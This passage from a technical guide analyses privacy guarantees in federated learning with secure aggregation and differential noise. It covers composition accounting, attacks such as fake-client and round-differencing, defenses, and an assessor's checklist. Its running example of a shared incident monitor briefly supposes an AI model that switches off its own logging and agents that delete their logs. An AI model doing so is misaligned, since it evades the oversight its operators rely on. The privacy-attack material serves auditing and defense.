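Wei and colleagues give both the basic and the advanced composition formulas for DDP-SA. For 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.1 per record and δ′ = 0.0001, they report a total ε of 24.09 under advanced composition, compared with 100 under basic composition. The 24.09 figure is correct, since the square-root term is 13.57 and the drift term is 10.52.

In the paper's own experiment, DDP-SA needed more rounds than that, converging after 1,218, for which the same formula gives ε ≈ 27.8 per record. The paper also lists 2,436 "communication rounds", which would give about 47. But 2,436 is exactly twice 1,218, and the training time of 203 minutes at 10 seconds per round matches 1,218. The paper seems to count each upload and download separately, and downloading the model adds nothing to ε.

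Even 27.8 overstates the loss. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) uses a central limit theorem under which the combined loss of many rounds, each with a small loss, approaches that of Gaussian noise. Here that gives μ ≈ 0.1 × √1,218 ≈ 3.5, or ε ≈ 18 at the same δ, which is still a weak guarantee. In the worst case, one record changes its client's gradient by the full threshold in every round. An observer who had all the client's noisy updates could then tell correctly whether the record was present about 96% of the time, compared with about 70% for an observer who saw only the sums of six clients. Over a long run, much of the protection therefore comes from the secret sharing, even for single records.

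The paper's advice on budgeting also needs correcting. It suggests dividing the total ε evenly by the number of rounds, which is basic composition. For a total of 24.09 over 1,000 rounds, that allows 0.024 per round and requires four times as much noise as the advanced formula would. The paper's alternative is to shrink the share by a constant factor in each round. If that factor is 0.99, the last of 1,000 rounds gets about 1/23,000 of the first round's budget, and its noise would be far larger than any update.

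### Subtracting one round from another

Secret sharing without noise has no such budget, and its secrecy is perfect in every round. But when the participants change between rounds, comparing the totals can still reveal an individual's data. In Steinke's example, an employer who sees only the number of staff receiving cancer treatment notices that it rises on the day a particular person joins.

In the earlier example, the three companies had values of 17, 40 and −11. If these stay the same for three rounds, with companies A and B taking part in the first, B and C in the second, and A and C in the third, the sums are 57, 29 and 6. The aggregator can then compute (57 − 29 + 6)/2 = 17, which is A's value. It can find the other two in the same way, even though each round revealed only its sum.

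The sums from successive rounds form a system of linear equations with one unknown update per client. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler et al., 2021) shows that if the server picks clients at random and their updates don't change, it usually has enough independent equations to solve for every update after about N rounds, where N is the number of clients. The paper proves that the server's chance of failure shrinks exponentially with N, provided that it selects a constant fraction of the clients each round.

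Real updates do change, so they also tested the attack on a small image classifier with 40 clients, eight per round. The server used the global models from rounds 260 to 299, when training had almost converged, to estimate every client's local model, with a mean error of 0.00172. This error is a squared distance relative to the squared length of the whole model, so the estimates were off by about 4% of the model's length. The server already knows the global model, and near convergence each local model lies close to it. The small difference between the two is what reveals private data, and a 4% error could be larger than that difference, so the low mean error doesn't show that the attack exposes private data.

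*Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) handles a harder case, in which the server doesn't know which clients took part in each round. It knows only how often each client took part in each block of ten rounds, which federated systems often record to monitor devices. Each client's attendance is a column of zeros and ones, and the summed updates restrict which columns are possible. The server searches for columns that fit both the sums and the counts, then solves for the individual updates. On artificial data with 10% of clients in each round, this recovered the full attendance record of 1,024 clients from 2,048 rounds.

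The result also made attacks on the data easier. Lam and colleagues reconstructed images from updates and scored them by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of similarity where higher is better. Images reconstructed from an average over ten clients scored 13.3. Separating the updates of 100 clients raised the score to 18.6. This was higher than the 16.0 from a single client's update in a single round, because the attack averages each client's updates over many rounds.

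These tests assumed that the server held the model fixed so that clients kept sending similar updates. A company could notice this because it would receive the same model repeatedly. When the model trained normally with a low learning rate, the attack recovered everything if clients made one pass over their data per round, but nothing if they made 32. At a learning rate ten times higher, the attack typically failed because the updates changed too much between rounds.

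### Grouping clients, or adding noise

In the rule that So and colleagues propose for choosing participants, the server sorts the clients into fixed batches, and either a whole batch takes part in a round or none of it does. With eight clients in four pairs and two pairs per round, only six different sets of participants are possible, instead of the 70 possible without batches. However the server combines the sums, it can't separate one client's update from its partner's. They also prove that any rule with this guarantee must group clients in this way.

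Larger batches hide each client among more others, but a single offline client keeps its whole batch out of the round. In tests with 120 clients and 12 per round, training with batches of six reached 65.0% accuracy on a ten-class image task, about the same as the 64.6% with random selection. Training with fixed groups of 12 reached 55.7%, because a complete group was often unavailable.

Batches limit the server to sums over at least six clients, but those sums are exact and can still reveal training data. Noise protects more directly against subtracting one round's total from another's. Suppose Company C takes part in one round of the worked example and misses the next, while the other 99 clients send the same updates in both. The difference between the two totals is C's update plus noise of standard deviation 28, so two candidate updates for C are only μ = 0.07 apart. That is less than the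 μ = 0.1 that the first total gives an observer who already knows the other 99 updates. The composition rules assume such an observer, so the total loss they give already covers every way of subtracting, averaging or solving for an update, whichever clients took part.

This argument also depends on fresh noise. If the 99 companies sent the same noisy updates in both rounds, their noise would cancel and C would be protected only by its own noise, at μ = 1. If a total has already been revealed, companies that repeat a failed round with their old noisy updates must therefore keep the same list of participants.

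Lam and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the updates and collecting fewer statistics about devices. But noise doesn't necessarily hide who took part. In their simulations, the server could compensate for more noise by using more of the model's parameters.

### Several training steps in one round

Each round takes time and bandwidth, so clients often take several training steps on their own data before sending the total change. If the privacy unit is a whole company, the extra steps don't increase the privacy loss, because the company clips the total change to length C and adds noise once.

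Record-level protection is harder, because a record can influence every step. Before 2024, a federation using the kinds of whole-number noise that suit secure aggregation had to either take one step per round and count everybody's noise, or take many steps and count only each client's own. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Heikkilä, 2024) removed this restriction with a short argument. Each client clips its gradients and adds noise at every step. If the clients released the noisy sum over all clients after each step, the composition rules would give the loss with everyone's noise counted. The clients actually release only the total of those sums, which is post-processing, so it can't reveal more. With Gaussian noise, ten steps in each of 100 rounds count as 1,000 releases, and μ is about 32 times its value for one step.

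The accuracy gained by taking more local steps per round depends on how scarce rounds are. With ten clients and 20 rounds, a small network that classified pictures of clothing gained about 16 percentage points when each client made a full pass over its data in each round, about 11 steps, instead of taking one step. A linear image classifier gained about 4 points, as did a model that predicted income from census data split among 51 clients. Existing convergence theory predicts no gain, so a federation would have to test this on its own task.

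Heikkilä assumes that no record appears in two clients' datasets. Companies that share incident reports or buy the same labelled examples from one supplier would break that assumption. A record held by two companies can shift the sum twice as far, which doubles μ for that record. Heikkilä also assumes an ideal trusted aggregator in the experiments instead of running a secure aggregation protocol.

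### Noise that partly cancels in later rounds

What matters for the final model is the running total of the updates, and fresh noise accumulates in it. Matrix mechanisms deliberately correlate the noise so that later rounds take back some of what earlier rounds added. Let each row of a matrix G hold one round's summed update, and let A be the matrix that turns those rows into running totals. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) splits A into a product BC and releases

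B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ

where Z is ordinary independent Gaussian noise. The observer learns no more than CG + Z, which is a single Gaussian release, so μ is the largest change that one client can make to CG, divided by the standard deviation of Z.

With two rounds, one choice of B and C adds noise z₁ in the first round and z₂ − ½z₁ in the second. The noise in the running total is then z₂ + ½z₁, which has a variance of 1.25 instead of 2. But a client that takes part only in the first round now affects both rows of CG, so the standard deviation of Z has to be about 12% larger.

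The advantage grows with the number of rounds. Suppose each company takes part in only one of 100 rounds and the whole run must have μ = 1. With fresh noise, the noise in the final total has a standard deviation of 20. Splitting A in the same way reduces that to about 5.

But correlated noise has no advantage for the final total when every company takes part in every round, as in the worked example. Replacing one company's updates in all 100 rounds could move the final total by 2 × 100 = 200, so μ = 1 requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at least 200 on that total, however the noise is divided among the rounds. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 per round already adds up to 20 × √100 = 200. Correlating the noise could improve only the earlier running totals.

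Matrix mechanisms suit federations with many clients that each take part rarely, but those clients can't cancel noise that someone else drew. A trusted server could cancel it for them. Bienstock and colleagues used secret sharing instead. The clients in each round hold shares of earlier noise and gradients, combine them with their own, and pass new shares to the next round's clients, so no one sees the noise. The protocol works as long as corrupted clients and dropouts together stay below half of each round's participants by some margin. On handwriting and next-word prediction, it trained more accurate models than adding fresh noise each round did. The researchers also considered using masks, but a dishonest server could then leave some of the noise terms out of the sum.

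### Rounds with more than one guarantee

Not every mechanism has a convenient μ, and some satisfy several pairs (ε, δ) at once. Suppose each round satisfies both (0.3, 0) and (0.15, 0.02). Adding up only one pair ignores the limit set by the other. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) gives the exact total for such rounds. In this example, the worst mechanism that satisfies both pairs behaves as if each round randomly used ε = 0.15 with probability 3/4 and ε = 0.3 with probability 1/4. Over 20 rounds, about five would use the higher value on average, whereas adding up (0.3, 0) alone assumes that all 20 do. Earlier bounds are close to the exact total for three rounds but much too high for 20.

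The same work gives an exact total for runs that mix rounds at two values of ε, which would suit a federation that uses Laplace noise and tightens its privacy budget halfway through. A federation that uses Gaussian noise doesn't need these theorems, because it can add up the squares of each round's μ.

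## When the aggregator or the clients break the assumptions

In the worked example, the 100 noisy sums give a total of μ = 1 only if 100 real companies take part in every round and each adds its noise. In most federations the aggregator decides who takes part and nobody checks the noise, so a client has to trust that both conditions hold.

### Surrounding one client with fakes

In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) attacked a federation that combined secure aggregation with noise sized to protect only the sum. The aggregator registers devices that it controls, then fills a round with one real client and those devices, which send zeros. Secure aggregation works as intended, but the sum it returns is the real client's noisy update.

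That update carries very little noise. Each of the M participating clients adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC/√(M − 1), compared with σC for full local noise. Many of the experiments use C = 1, σ = 0.1 and 100 clients, so each client adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 to every coordinate.

To recover the data from the update, the aggregator also alters the model, setting the first layer's weights so that each neuron responds to only a few records. Dividing the gradient of a neuron's weights by the gradient of its bias then recovers a record, as it did for the toy monitor, but now with noise. Many neurons respond to the same record, so the aggregator gets many noisy copies, groups similar ones and averages each group. For batches of 10 and 20 small colour photographs, this produced recognisable pictures. For film reviews, the aggregator replaced each noisy word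 vector with the nearest known one and recovered the original sentences.

The attack needs a round in which almost all the clients are fake. In a test with 50 participants holding 20 images each, the gradients of a single real client among fakes exposed 87% of its images individually, meaning that some neuron's gradient contained that image and no other. (The paper's table gives 87%, but its text gives 95%.) The share fell to 40% with ten real clients in the round and to zero with 40 real clients. But the aggregator needs only one round of mostly fake clients per victim, so it can behave properly in all the others and still end up with a good model.

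Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google researchers added 189 fake devices to the training of the company's keyboard, alongside real users' devices. This was a research project on Google's own system, so it shows that an operator can add fake devices, but not that anyone has used them to spy on users. With 189 fakes, an aggregator can fill every place but one in a round of up to 190 devices. The more recent keyboard training that Daly and colleagues describe used 6,500 devices per round.

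### What full local noise would have preserved

In the worked example, a company that adds noise of 2 has μ = 1 for the round even if the other 99 participants are fakes. A doctored model doesn't change this, because the company clips its update and adds noise after computing the update from the model. A company that adds noise of 0.2 has μ = 10 in the same situation. Even with noise of 2, μ reaches 10 if the aggregator surrounds the same company with fakes in all 100 rounds.

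The noise in the experiments was much lighter than either of these. Even with 100 real clients, the noise on the sum would have been 0.1, which gives μ = 20 for a client's whole update. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so an update of length 1 that encoded only one such photograph would have entries of about 0.018. The image would remain visible under noise of 0.01 but not under noise of 0.2. Repeating the photograph within the update and averaging the copies doesn't help, because clipping limits the combined length of all the copies.

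The aggregator probably could not reconstruct images from a company that adds noise of 0.2. Text is at more risk, because the attacker only has to pick the nearest of a limited set of known words. At μ = 10, the aggregator can still test a specific suspicion, such as whether the company's agents delete their logs, and be right almost every time if the two candidate updates are far apart. This may be the more realistic attack on a federation that shares monitor verdicts.

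Companies are better placed than phones to notice a manipulated model. Boenisch and colleagues argue that phones have no foolproof way to tell a manipulated model from a trained one, because each phone sees the model only now and then. Companies that take part in every round can ask the aggregator to publish each noisy total and the rule for applying it. Each company can then compute the next model and compare it with the one it receives. Publishing the totals does not reduce privacy, because participants can already work them out from successive models.

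The same comparison detects an aggregator that sends different models to different clients. Boenisch and colleagues describe an attack by Pasquini and colleagues in which every client except the victim gets a model that produces gradients of zero. The other clients still add their noise to those zeros, so noise sized for the sum still protects the victim from this attack, though not from one that uses fake clients.

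### Checking who takes part

Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Lotto*, take the choice of participants away from the aggregator. They built their system for large populations of phones, and it works like this:

1. The aggregator announces the round number and the size of the population. A phone refuses to go on if the population is smaller than an agreed minimum.
2. Each phone feeds the round number and its secret key into a verifiable random function. This returns a random-looking number and a proof, which anyone can check against the phone's public key.
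3. A phone comes forward if its number falls below a threshold, which lets through about 1.3 times as many phones as the round needs.
4. The aggregator drops the surplus at random and sends the final list, with the proofs, to every participant. The participants check the proofs, sign the list and compare signatures.

Each key gives exactly one number per round, so a phone that colludes with the aggregator can't keep drawing numbers until it is selected. The aggregator can still cheat by dropping only honest phones when it removes the surplus, but this raises the expected share of colluding phones by a factor of only about 1.3.

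Jiang and colleagues consider 200,000 phones, of which 1,000 collude, with 200 places per round. An aggregator that chooses freely can fill every place with colluders. Under *Lotto*, the chance that colluders take more than 5% of the places in a round is about one in eight million. For a full training run on handwritten characters, *Lotto* keeps ε at 1.8, while ε reaches 265 if the aggregator chooses freely. In their tests, *Lotto* made rounds at most 10% longer.

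*Lotto* keeps the share of colluders in a round close to their share in the population, but it doesn't limit their share in the population. Its protection therefore depends on the registry that ties keys to identities, which Jiang and colleagues assume works independently of the aggregator. Boenisch and colleagues doubt that it would, because an aggregator could register fake clients before training starts. *Lotto* argues that registering many fakes would be difficult because registries usually demand a verifiable identity, such as the personal identity document that Hong Kong's postal service requires for a certificate. This is a good answer for phones, since the aggregator would need a number of fakes comparable to the real population.

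A federation of 100 companies doesn't need to choose participants by lottery because, as Jiang and colleagues note, all clients can take part at once when there are only tens or hundreds of them. The companies can sign a fixed membership list and have the share servers reject any round that departs from it. The fake clients to look for are then shell companies and subsidiaries. A developer with ten subsidiaries on the list can pool what all ten know, so a cautious company calculates its μ using only the members whose owners it knows.

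The aggregator needs fewer accomplices to unmask a client's update if the federation uses pairwise masks instead of share servers. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, clients help to reveal one of two secrets about each participant, depending on whether it dropped out. Suppose 100 clients take part, any 70 can rebuild a secret, and 40 collude with the aggregator. The aggregator tells 30 of the honest clients that the victim dropped out and the other 30 that it stayed. Each group of 30 plus the 40 colluders makes 70, so the aggregator can rebuild both secrets and unmask the victim's update. With additive sharing, 40 colluding clients would expose only the noisy sum of the other 60 updates, including the victim's.

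### Sums without noise

Noise costs accuracy, so it is tempting to leave it out and rely on the other clients' updates to hide each one. The best case for this comes from Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, who measured leakage as mutual information. This is the number of bits by which seeing the sum reduces an observer's uncertainty about one client's update, averaged over everything that could happen. For N clients whose data come from the same distribution, they prove a limit per round of roughly

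(d\*/2) · log(N/(N − 1)) + K·d\*/((N − 1)B)

where d\* is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, B is the batch size and K is a constant. The limit shrinks about as fast as 1/N. It also adds up over rounds, so 100 rounds can leak 100 times as much.

Their measurements fit the formula. With more than 20 clients, one round leaked less than 2% of the information in a batch of handwritten digits and less than 5% of that in a batch of small colour photographs. A standard reconstruction attack also produced worse images as the number of clients grew. With 1,000 clients, leakage fell only from 0.046% with almost no noise (ε = 5,000) to 0.034% with strong noise (ε = 5). Accuracy was above 90% with almost no noise and below 50% at ε = 10.

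Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*. They gave the server two candidate updates for one client and the exact sum of 60 to 90 clients' updates, and tested whether it could identify which candidate the client had sent. The server simulated 25,000 updates to learn how the other clients' updates usually vary, and treated the sum of those clients' updates as Gaussian noise with the same pattern of variation. The researchers chose the pair of candidates that this noise would hide least well.

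On census data with a model of 210 parameters, the server could keep both its false positive and false negative rates at about 0.5% (μ ≈ 5.2) from a single round. Going from 60 to 90 clients barely helped. On handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters, the server did even better. This was the first round of training, when the server has seen the least.

Ngo and colleagues explain why the other companies' updates are poor noise for hiding one company's update. Suppose 99 other companies each send an update of length at most 1. The variance of their sum, totaled over all d directions, is at most 99, so in at least one direction it is at most 99/d. Two candidate updates that differ by 2 along that direction are then at least 2√(d/99) standard deviations apart. This gives μ ≥ 5.6 for the monitor with 769 parameters and μ ≥ 201 for a model with a million. If each company deliberately adds noise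 with standard deviation 2 in every direction, μ is 0.1 in both cases, because that noise is equally strong in every direction.

The two results are compatible because both depend on the ratio of dimensions to clients. If gradients vary in all 769 directions, the first term of the formula from Elkordy and colleagues allows a leak of between five and six bits per round with 100 companies. That is a tiny fraction of a dataset, but one bit is enough to tell two candidates apart. Small percentages can also mislead. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that one colour photograph contains 1,403 bits of information, so a 5% leak from a batch of 32 is about 2,200 bits, more than one photograph contains. An average also doesn't show whether the leak is spread thinly over the batch or falls mostly on one record.

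Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not imply any finite ε. In their counterexample, three clients send updates whose last quarter is all zeros, and the fourth client's update has nonzero values there. Anyone who sees the sum can read that quarter of the fourth update exactly. They consider this unlikely in practice, and it is unlikely under their assumption that all clients draw data from one distribution.

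A federation of monitors is a harder case, because a company that has seen a kind of incident no other company has seen is the most likely to send an update in a direction nobody else covers. In a follow-up, *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, three of the same researchers (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) prove that a noiseless sum can be differentially private only if every gradient a record could produce lies in the space that the other records' gradients span. Ordinary random batches fail this test, and so do models with more parameters than training records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the clients still have to add noise, and propose adding it mainly in the directions where gradients vary least.

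An assessor can spot a design without noise from its documents, which will describe secure aggregation but give no ε. If a design claims to add noise, the assessor can audit it by running the test by Ngo and colleagues in a simulated round. If the server's error rates are lower than the stated μ allows, the noise is missing or too weak.

### Clients that leave out their noise

With noise of 2, a company that skips its noise mainly harms itself. With noise of 0.2, a company has more reason to skip it, because its own noise gives it little protection and mostly protects the other 99. Leaving it out also makes the shared model slightly more accurate, and the share servers can't detect this from the random pieces they receive.

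If a company leaves out its noise, the other companies' guarantees weaken as if it had colluded. Jiang and colleagues simulated this with 700 clients, 70 of whom took part in each of 50 rounds. When 40% of the participants left out their noise, a run planned for ε = 6 ended at ε = 11.8.

In a large model, you can tell from the sum that a company has left out its noise. With a million parameters, the 100 updates add up to a length of at most 100, which contributes at most 0.01 to the average squared coordinate. If every company adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 2, so the average squared coordinate should be between 4 and 4.01, give or take about 0.006. One company without noise lowers it by 0.04. The check doesn't identify the company, and it fails for the monitor with 769 parameters, where the updates alone could contribute 13 to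 the average.

It also can't catch a company that adds noise and then tells the aggregator what the noise was. A cryptographic proof that each company added the right amount of noise has the same gap, as Boenisch and colleagues point out, because an aggregator that controls fake clients knows their noise and can subtract it. Clients can also send false data to spoil the model, and noise doesn't prevent that.

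### Letting secure hardware add the noise

All these failures arise because the clients supply the noise. Boenisch and colleagues suggested a protocol that always adds enough noise to the sum, whichever clients take part, but they expected the overhead of the joint computation to be prohibitive. Google's new keyboard system adds the noise inside trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor that can prove what code they are running.

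Before a phone uploads its data, it checks two entries in a public log. One describes the software of a key service, which also runs in secure hardware, and the other specifies the exact program that may process the data. The phone encrypts its data under a key tied to that program, and the key service releases the decryption key only to a machine whose hardware proves it is running that program. Anyone can read the program and check how much noise it adds. The key service also records which rounds have finished, so the operator can't rerun one to get a second result with fresh noise.

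Daly and colleagues report these gains:

- Coverage: for a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million devices in 38 days, 24% of those available. The new one collected data from 17.8 million in about six days and used all of it.
- Noise: over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the same privacy budget needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54. The program has all the data from the start, so it can limit each device to three rounds where the old system needed up to eight.
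- Privacy: in a live comparison with 3.5 million users in each group, a model with a third of the previous privacy budget did as well on typing speed and corrections. On the μ scale, the budget fell from about 1.13 to 0.66 for a whole training run.
- Time: training took three weeks instead of two months.

Because the phones no longer compute gradients, fake phones can't reduce this noise, real phones can't omit it, and the operator can't send a phone a tampered model. The operator can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses, but not what they contain.

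The system's weak point is its hardware. It runs on AMD and Intel processors, whose known limitations include side channels, which let whoever runs the machine learn about the data from timing or memory use without breaking the encryption. Clients have to trust the chip makers, the people who wrote the published code, and whoever checks that code for mistakes in the noise. They also have to trust the software on the phone that checks the log. Boenisch and colleagues warn that the company running the server usually writes that software too, though a federation of companies could write its own.

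The two designs also fail differently. If every share server colludes against a company that adds noise of 2, the company's own noise still gives it μ = 1 per round. Anyone who breaks the secure hardware gets the raw training data without noise. Google's keys expire after a set time, which limits how much data one break exposes, but Google enforces the expiry only on a best-effort basis. A company could add its own noise before uploading, but it would then lose much of the accuracy the hardware was supposed to provide. For agent transcripts or incident lists, local noise and share servers seem the safer choice wherever the model is small enough to train that way.

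### A checklist for the assessor

1. Establish what the stated ε hides: one record, one company's whole update or a group of companies. Check that it covers replacing the update and not only leaving it out.
2. Ask for two values of μ over the full number of rounds, one for an observer of the sums and one for an observer of a company's own noisy updates. In the worked example they are 1 and 10.
3. Find out where the clipping bound comes from. If clients compute it from private data, the stated ε is incomplete.
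4. Ask who admits members and who picks participants. Recompute μ for the sums using only members with known, separate owners.
5. Confirm that the share servers compare participant lists, release one total per round and refuse rounds below a minimum size. Ask to see a round that they refused.
6. Check that different organisations run the share servers on different infrastructure, and that they delete each round's shares.
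7. Have one company recompute the model from the published totals and compare it with the model it received.
8. Read the code that draws the noise. It should use whole numbers on the same grid as the data and a cryptographic random generator.
9. Measure the spread of the summed updates in a few rounds and compare it with the noise the design promises.
10. If secure hardware adds the noise, ask who outside the operator has read the published program, which chips it runs on and how long the keys last.
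11. Work out what an attacker would learn about one company if every other party colluded, and ask the company whether it could live with that.

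## Why correlated updates weaken the promise

The attacks in the previous section all required someone to break the protocol. Even if everyone follows it, an observer can learn a good deal about one company from other companies' updates when the companies are similar.

Updates in such a federation can be correlated in three ways, which affect the guarantee differently. Several companies' updates may share a cause, such as an underlying AI model that makes their agents behave alike. One company's data may influence another company's update. Companies may also draw the same noise.

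### A fact that several companies share

Suppose ten of the 100 companies build their agents on the same model, and that model tends to switch off its own logging. The ten companies see similar incidents and compute their updates from the same shared monitor, so their updates tend to point in similar directions. In the worst case, the fact about the model shifts each of the ten updates by 2, from one extreme to the opposite one, and so moves the sum by 20, as replacing the updates of ten subsidiaries would. The noise on the sum also has a standard deviation of 20, so for an observer who knows the other 90 updates, μ = 20/20 = 1. For a fact that moves the updates of k companies,

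μ = 2k/20 = k/10

If n companies each clip their updates to a bound of C and add noise of standard deviation σ, this becomes (2C/σ) · k/√n. One round's sum can therefore reveal a behavior of the shared model as clearly as a company's own noisy update reveals a fact about that company alone.

| Companies that share the fact | μ, one round's sum | μ, the sums of 100 rounds | μ, those companies' own noisy updates, one round |
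|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

In the last column, k separate updates with μ = 1 each combine to μ = √k. When all 100 companies share the fact, secret sharing does nothing to hide it. An observer who held every noisy update would test for the fact by adding them up, so the sum reveals exactly as much about it as all the noisy updates together.

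This gets worse in a larger federation if the same fraction of members share the fact. With 10,000 companies, each company's own μ in one round falls to 0.01, but μ for a fact that a tenth of them share is 1,000/√10,000 = 10.

The full shift of 2 is a maximum. If the model's habit moves each update by only 0.2, μ for ten companies is 0.1 in one round and 1 over 100 rounds. The change in the sum also depends on the directions of the shifts. Ten full shifts at right angles to one another would move the sum by only about 6.3, which gives μ = 0.32. If five updates moved one way and five moved equally far the opposite way, the sum would not change.

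Differential privacy still holds for each of the ten companies. If one of them leaves the federation, the other nine still expose the fact at μ ≈ 0.9. An observer guessing whether the model disables its logging is then right 67% of the time instead of 69%. The guarantee of μ = 0.1 covers only this two-percentage-point difference from the company's participation.

### One company's data in another company's update

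*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2019) describes a mother, Ada, and her son, Byron, who both answer a survey about a genetic disease. Differential privacy at level ε limits how much either answer can affect the published result. But Ada's genes affect the result through both her own answer and Byron's, so changing her genes could have an effect of up to 2ε. Changing Byron's genes would not change Ada's, so the limit for his genes stays at ε.

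Suppose Company A sends its incident logs to Companies B and C, which add them to their own training data. If A's logs had been different, all three updates could have been different, and the sum could have moved by 6 instead of 2. For one round, that raises μ from 0.1 to 0.3, and ε at δ = 0.00001 from 0.34 to about 1.1. The stated ε of 0.34 is still correct if only A's update changes, but it is too small for a change in A's logs, which are what A wants to hide.

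Local noise doesn't solve this problem because it limits only what each company's own message reveals. If all the share servers collude, they hold three noisy updates that depend on A's logs, and μ rises from 1 to √3 ≈ 1.7.

The composition rules already cover how A's update influences later rounds through the shared model. They don't cover information that passes between companies outside the protocol, such as shared logs or the labels one company's monitor gives another's data.

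A company can do more about influence than about a shared cause. Company A can stop sending its logs to B and C, but a company that builds on a popular model can't change what the model does in other companies' products.

When one party's data influences another's, the parties also have to decide whose loss to count. In the survey's example, changing Ada's genes has an effect of 2ε and changing Byron's has an effect of ε, for a total of 3ε. Changing both at once has an effect of only 2ε, because half of Ada's effect passes through Byron's genes. Tschantz and colleagues prefer 3ε when the variables describe separate people, since each person suffers a loss, and 2ε when variables such as weight and waist size describe the same person. By that reasoning, a developer and an independent customer would count both losses, while two departments of one company would count the joint effect.

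### Companies that draw the same noise

In the example with three companies, the clipped values of A and C were 0.31 and 0.38. Suppose both add the same noise, 1.43, and send 1.74 and 1.81. An observer who obtains both subtracts one from the other:

1.81 − 1.74 = 0.07

The observer gets the exact difference between the two private values in every coordinate, and therefore the exact difference between the two updates.

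A's noisy update on its own still has μ = 1, so testing only A's software would not reveal a problem. The proofs for the sum and for several updates together also require the companies' noise to be independent. Independence can fail by accident, for instance if the companies install the same training package with a fixed random seed or start their virtual machines from the same saved snapshot.

The problem may not be visible in the sum either. If two of the 100 companies share their noise, the spread of the noise on the sum rises only from 20 to 20.2. Measuring the spread would reveal this increase in a model with a million parameters, but not in the monitor, which has 769.

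Noise can also cancel in the sum. If every pair of companies had noise with a correlation of −1/99, the noise of all 100 would add up to exactly zero, even though each company's noise would look normal and any two would look almost unrelated. Pairwise masks cancel this way, and a programmer who reused the mask generator for the privacy noise would get the same result. Some simulation software also produces random draws in pairs of opposite sign to reduce error, and two companies that each received one draw from the same pair would cancel each other's noise.

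A shared seed can break the secret sharing as well. Companies A and B encoded their noisy values as 17 and 40, modulo 101. Suppose both draw the same random shares, 62 and 30, for Servers 1 and 2:

- A's share for Server 3 is 17 − 62 − 30, or 26 modulo 101.
- B's share for Server 3 is 40 − 62 − 30, or 49 modulo 101.

Server 3 subtracts 26 from 49 and gets 23, which is 40 − 17, the difference between the two noisy values. It has learned this without colluding with anyone. If the companies' noise also came from the same seed, the difference would contain no noise.

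### How far the odds can move

When updates share a cause, the observer still learns the fact even though the ordinary guarantee holds. Inferential privacy measures this kind of loss. An output is ν-inferentially private if, for any two possible values of one person's data, seeing the output multiplies the odds between them by at most e^ν, counting whatever the observer can infer from other people's data.

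Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, asked how large ν can be under ε-differential privacy alone. If people's data are independent, ν = ε. At the opposite extreme, they consider Athena and her identical twin Adina, whose records always match. Changing Athena's record also changes Adina's, so the observer compares databases that differ in both records, and ν can reach 2ε. With n identical clones, ν can reach nε.

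*Impact of Prior Knowledge and Data Correlation on Privacy Leakage* (Li, Ren et al., 2019) uses a similar example with two yes-or-no records and a noisy sum. Suppose the noise is Laplace noise with ε = 1, the observer initially believes there is a 50% chance that the first record is a yes, and the noisy sum is 2.

- Independent records: the belief rises to 73%.
- Records that are always equal: it rises to 88%, because the true sum can only be 0 or 2.
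- Records that are always opposite: it stays at 50%, because the true sum is 1 either way.

In both correlated cases, an observer who knew the second record would have known the first before seeing any output, so an observer who knows less beforehand can learn more from the output. In the federation, someone who already knew nine companies' incidents would know about the model the companies share, and could learn at most μ = 0.1 more about the tenth company from the sum.

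Ordinary mechanisms can reach the worst case. Suppose Laplace noise of scale 1/ε hides a count of how many of n people have some trait. The noisy count is zero or less with probability ½ if nobody has the trait, and ½e^(−nε) if everyone does. If all n people have identical data, seeing a count of zero or less therefore multiplies the odds that nobody has the trait by e^(nε). Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that no ε-differentially private mechanism can change the odds by a larger factor when the data are positively affiliated, meaning that any two people's data are positively correlated even after fixing everyone else's. Extreme totals in DDP-SA, which also uses Laplace noise, come arbitrarily close to the same factor.

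Weak correlations are less harmful, and Ghosh and Kleinberg give a bound for them. The influence of one company on another is half the logarithm of the largest factor by which changing the first company's data can change the probability of anything about the second's, with everyone else's data fixed. If the influences on each company add up to at most 1 − s, for some s above zero, then

ν ≤ 2ε/s

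In a federation of 100 companies, the theorem is useful only if they influence each other very weakly. If each company can change the probabilities for every other by at most 1%, the influences on each add up to about 0.49, and ν is at most 3.9ε. At 2%, they add up to 0.98 and the bound is about 101ε, which is worse than the 100ε that holds for 100 clones. At 3%, the theorem gives no bound. A better proof could not remove the growth as s shrinks, because Ghosh and Kleinberg also found a family of correlations for which ν/ε grows in proportion to 1/s.

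That family is a tree descended from Zeus, who either has a trait or lacks it. Each child matches its parent with probability p. If every parent has d children, the effect depends on whether 2p − 1 is above or below 1/d. With ten children per parent, the threshold is p = 0.55, only slightly above chance. Below the threshold, a small enough ε can make Zeus's privacy loss as small as desired. Above it, if the tree can grow without limit, ν stays above a fixed positive minimum however small ε is, because many distant descendants each carry a little evidence about Zeus. Models fine-tuned from other fine-tuned models form trees of this kind, though a federation of 100 is too small for the minimum to apply strictly.

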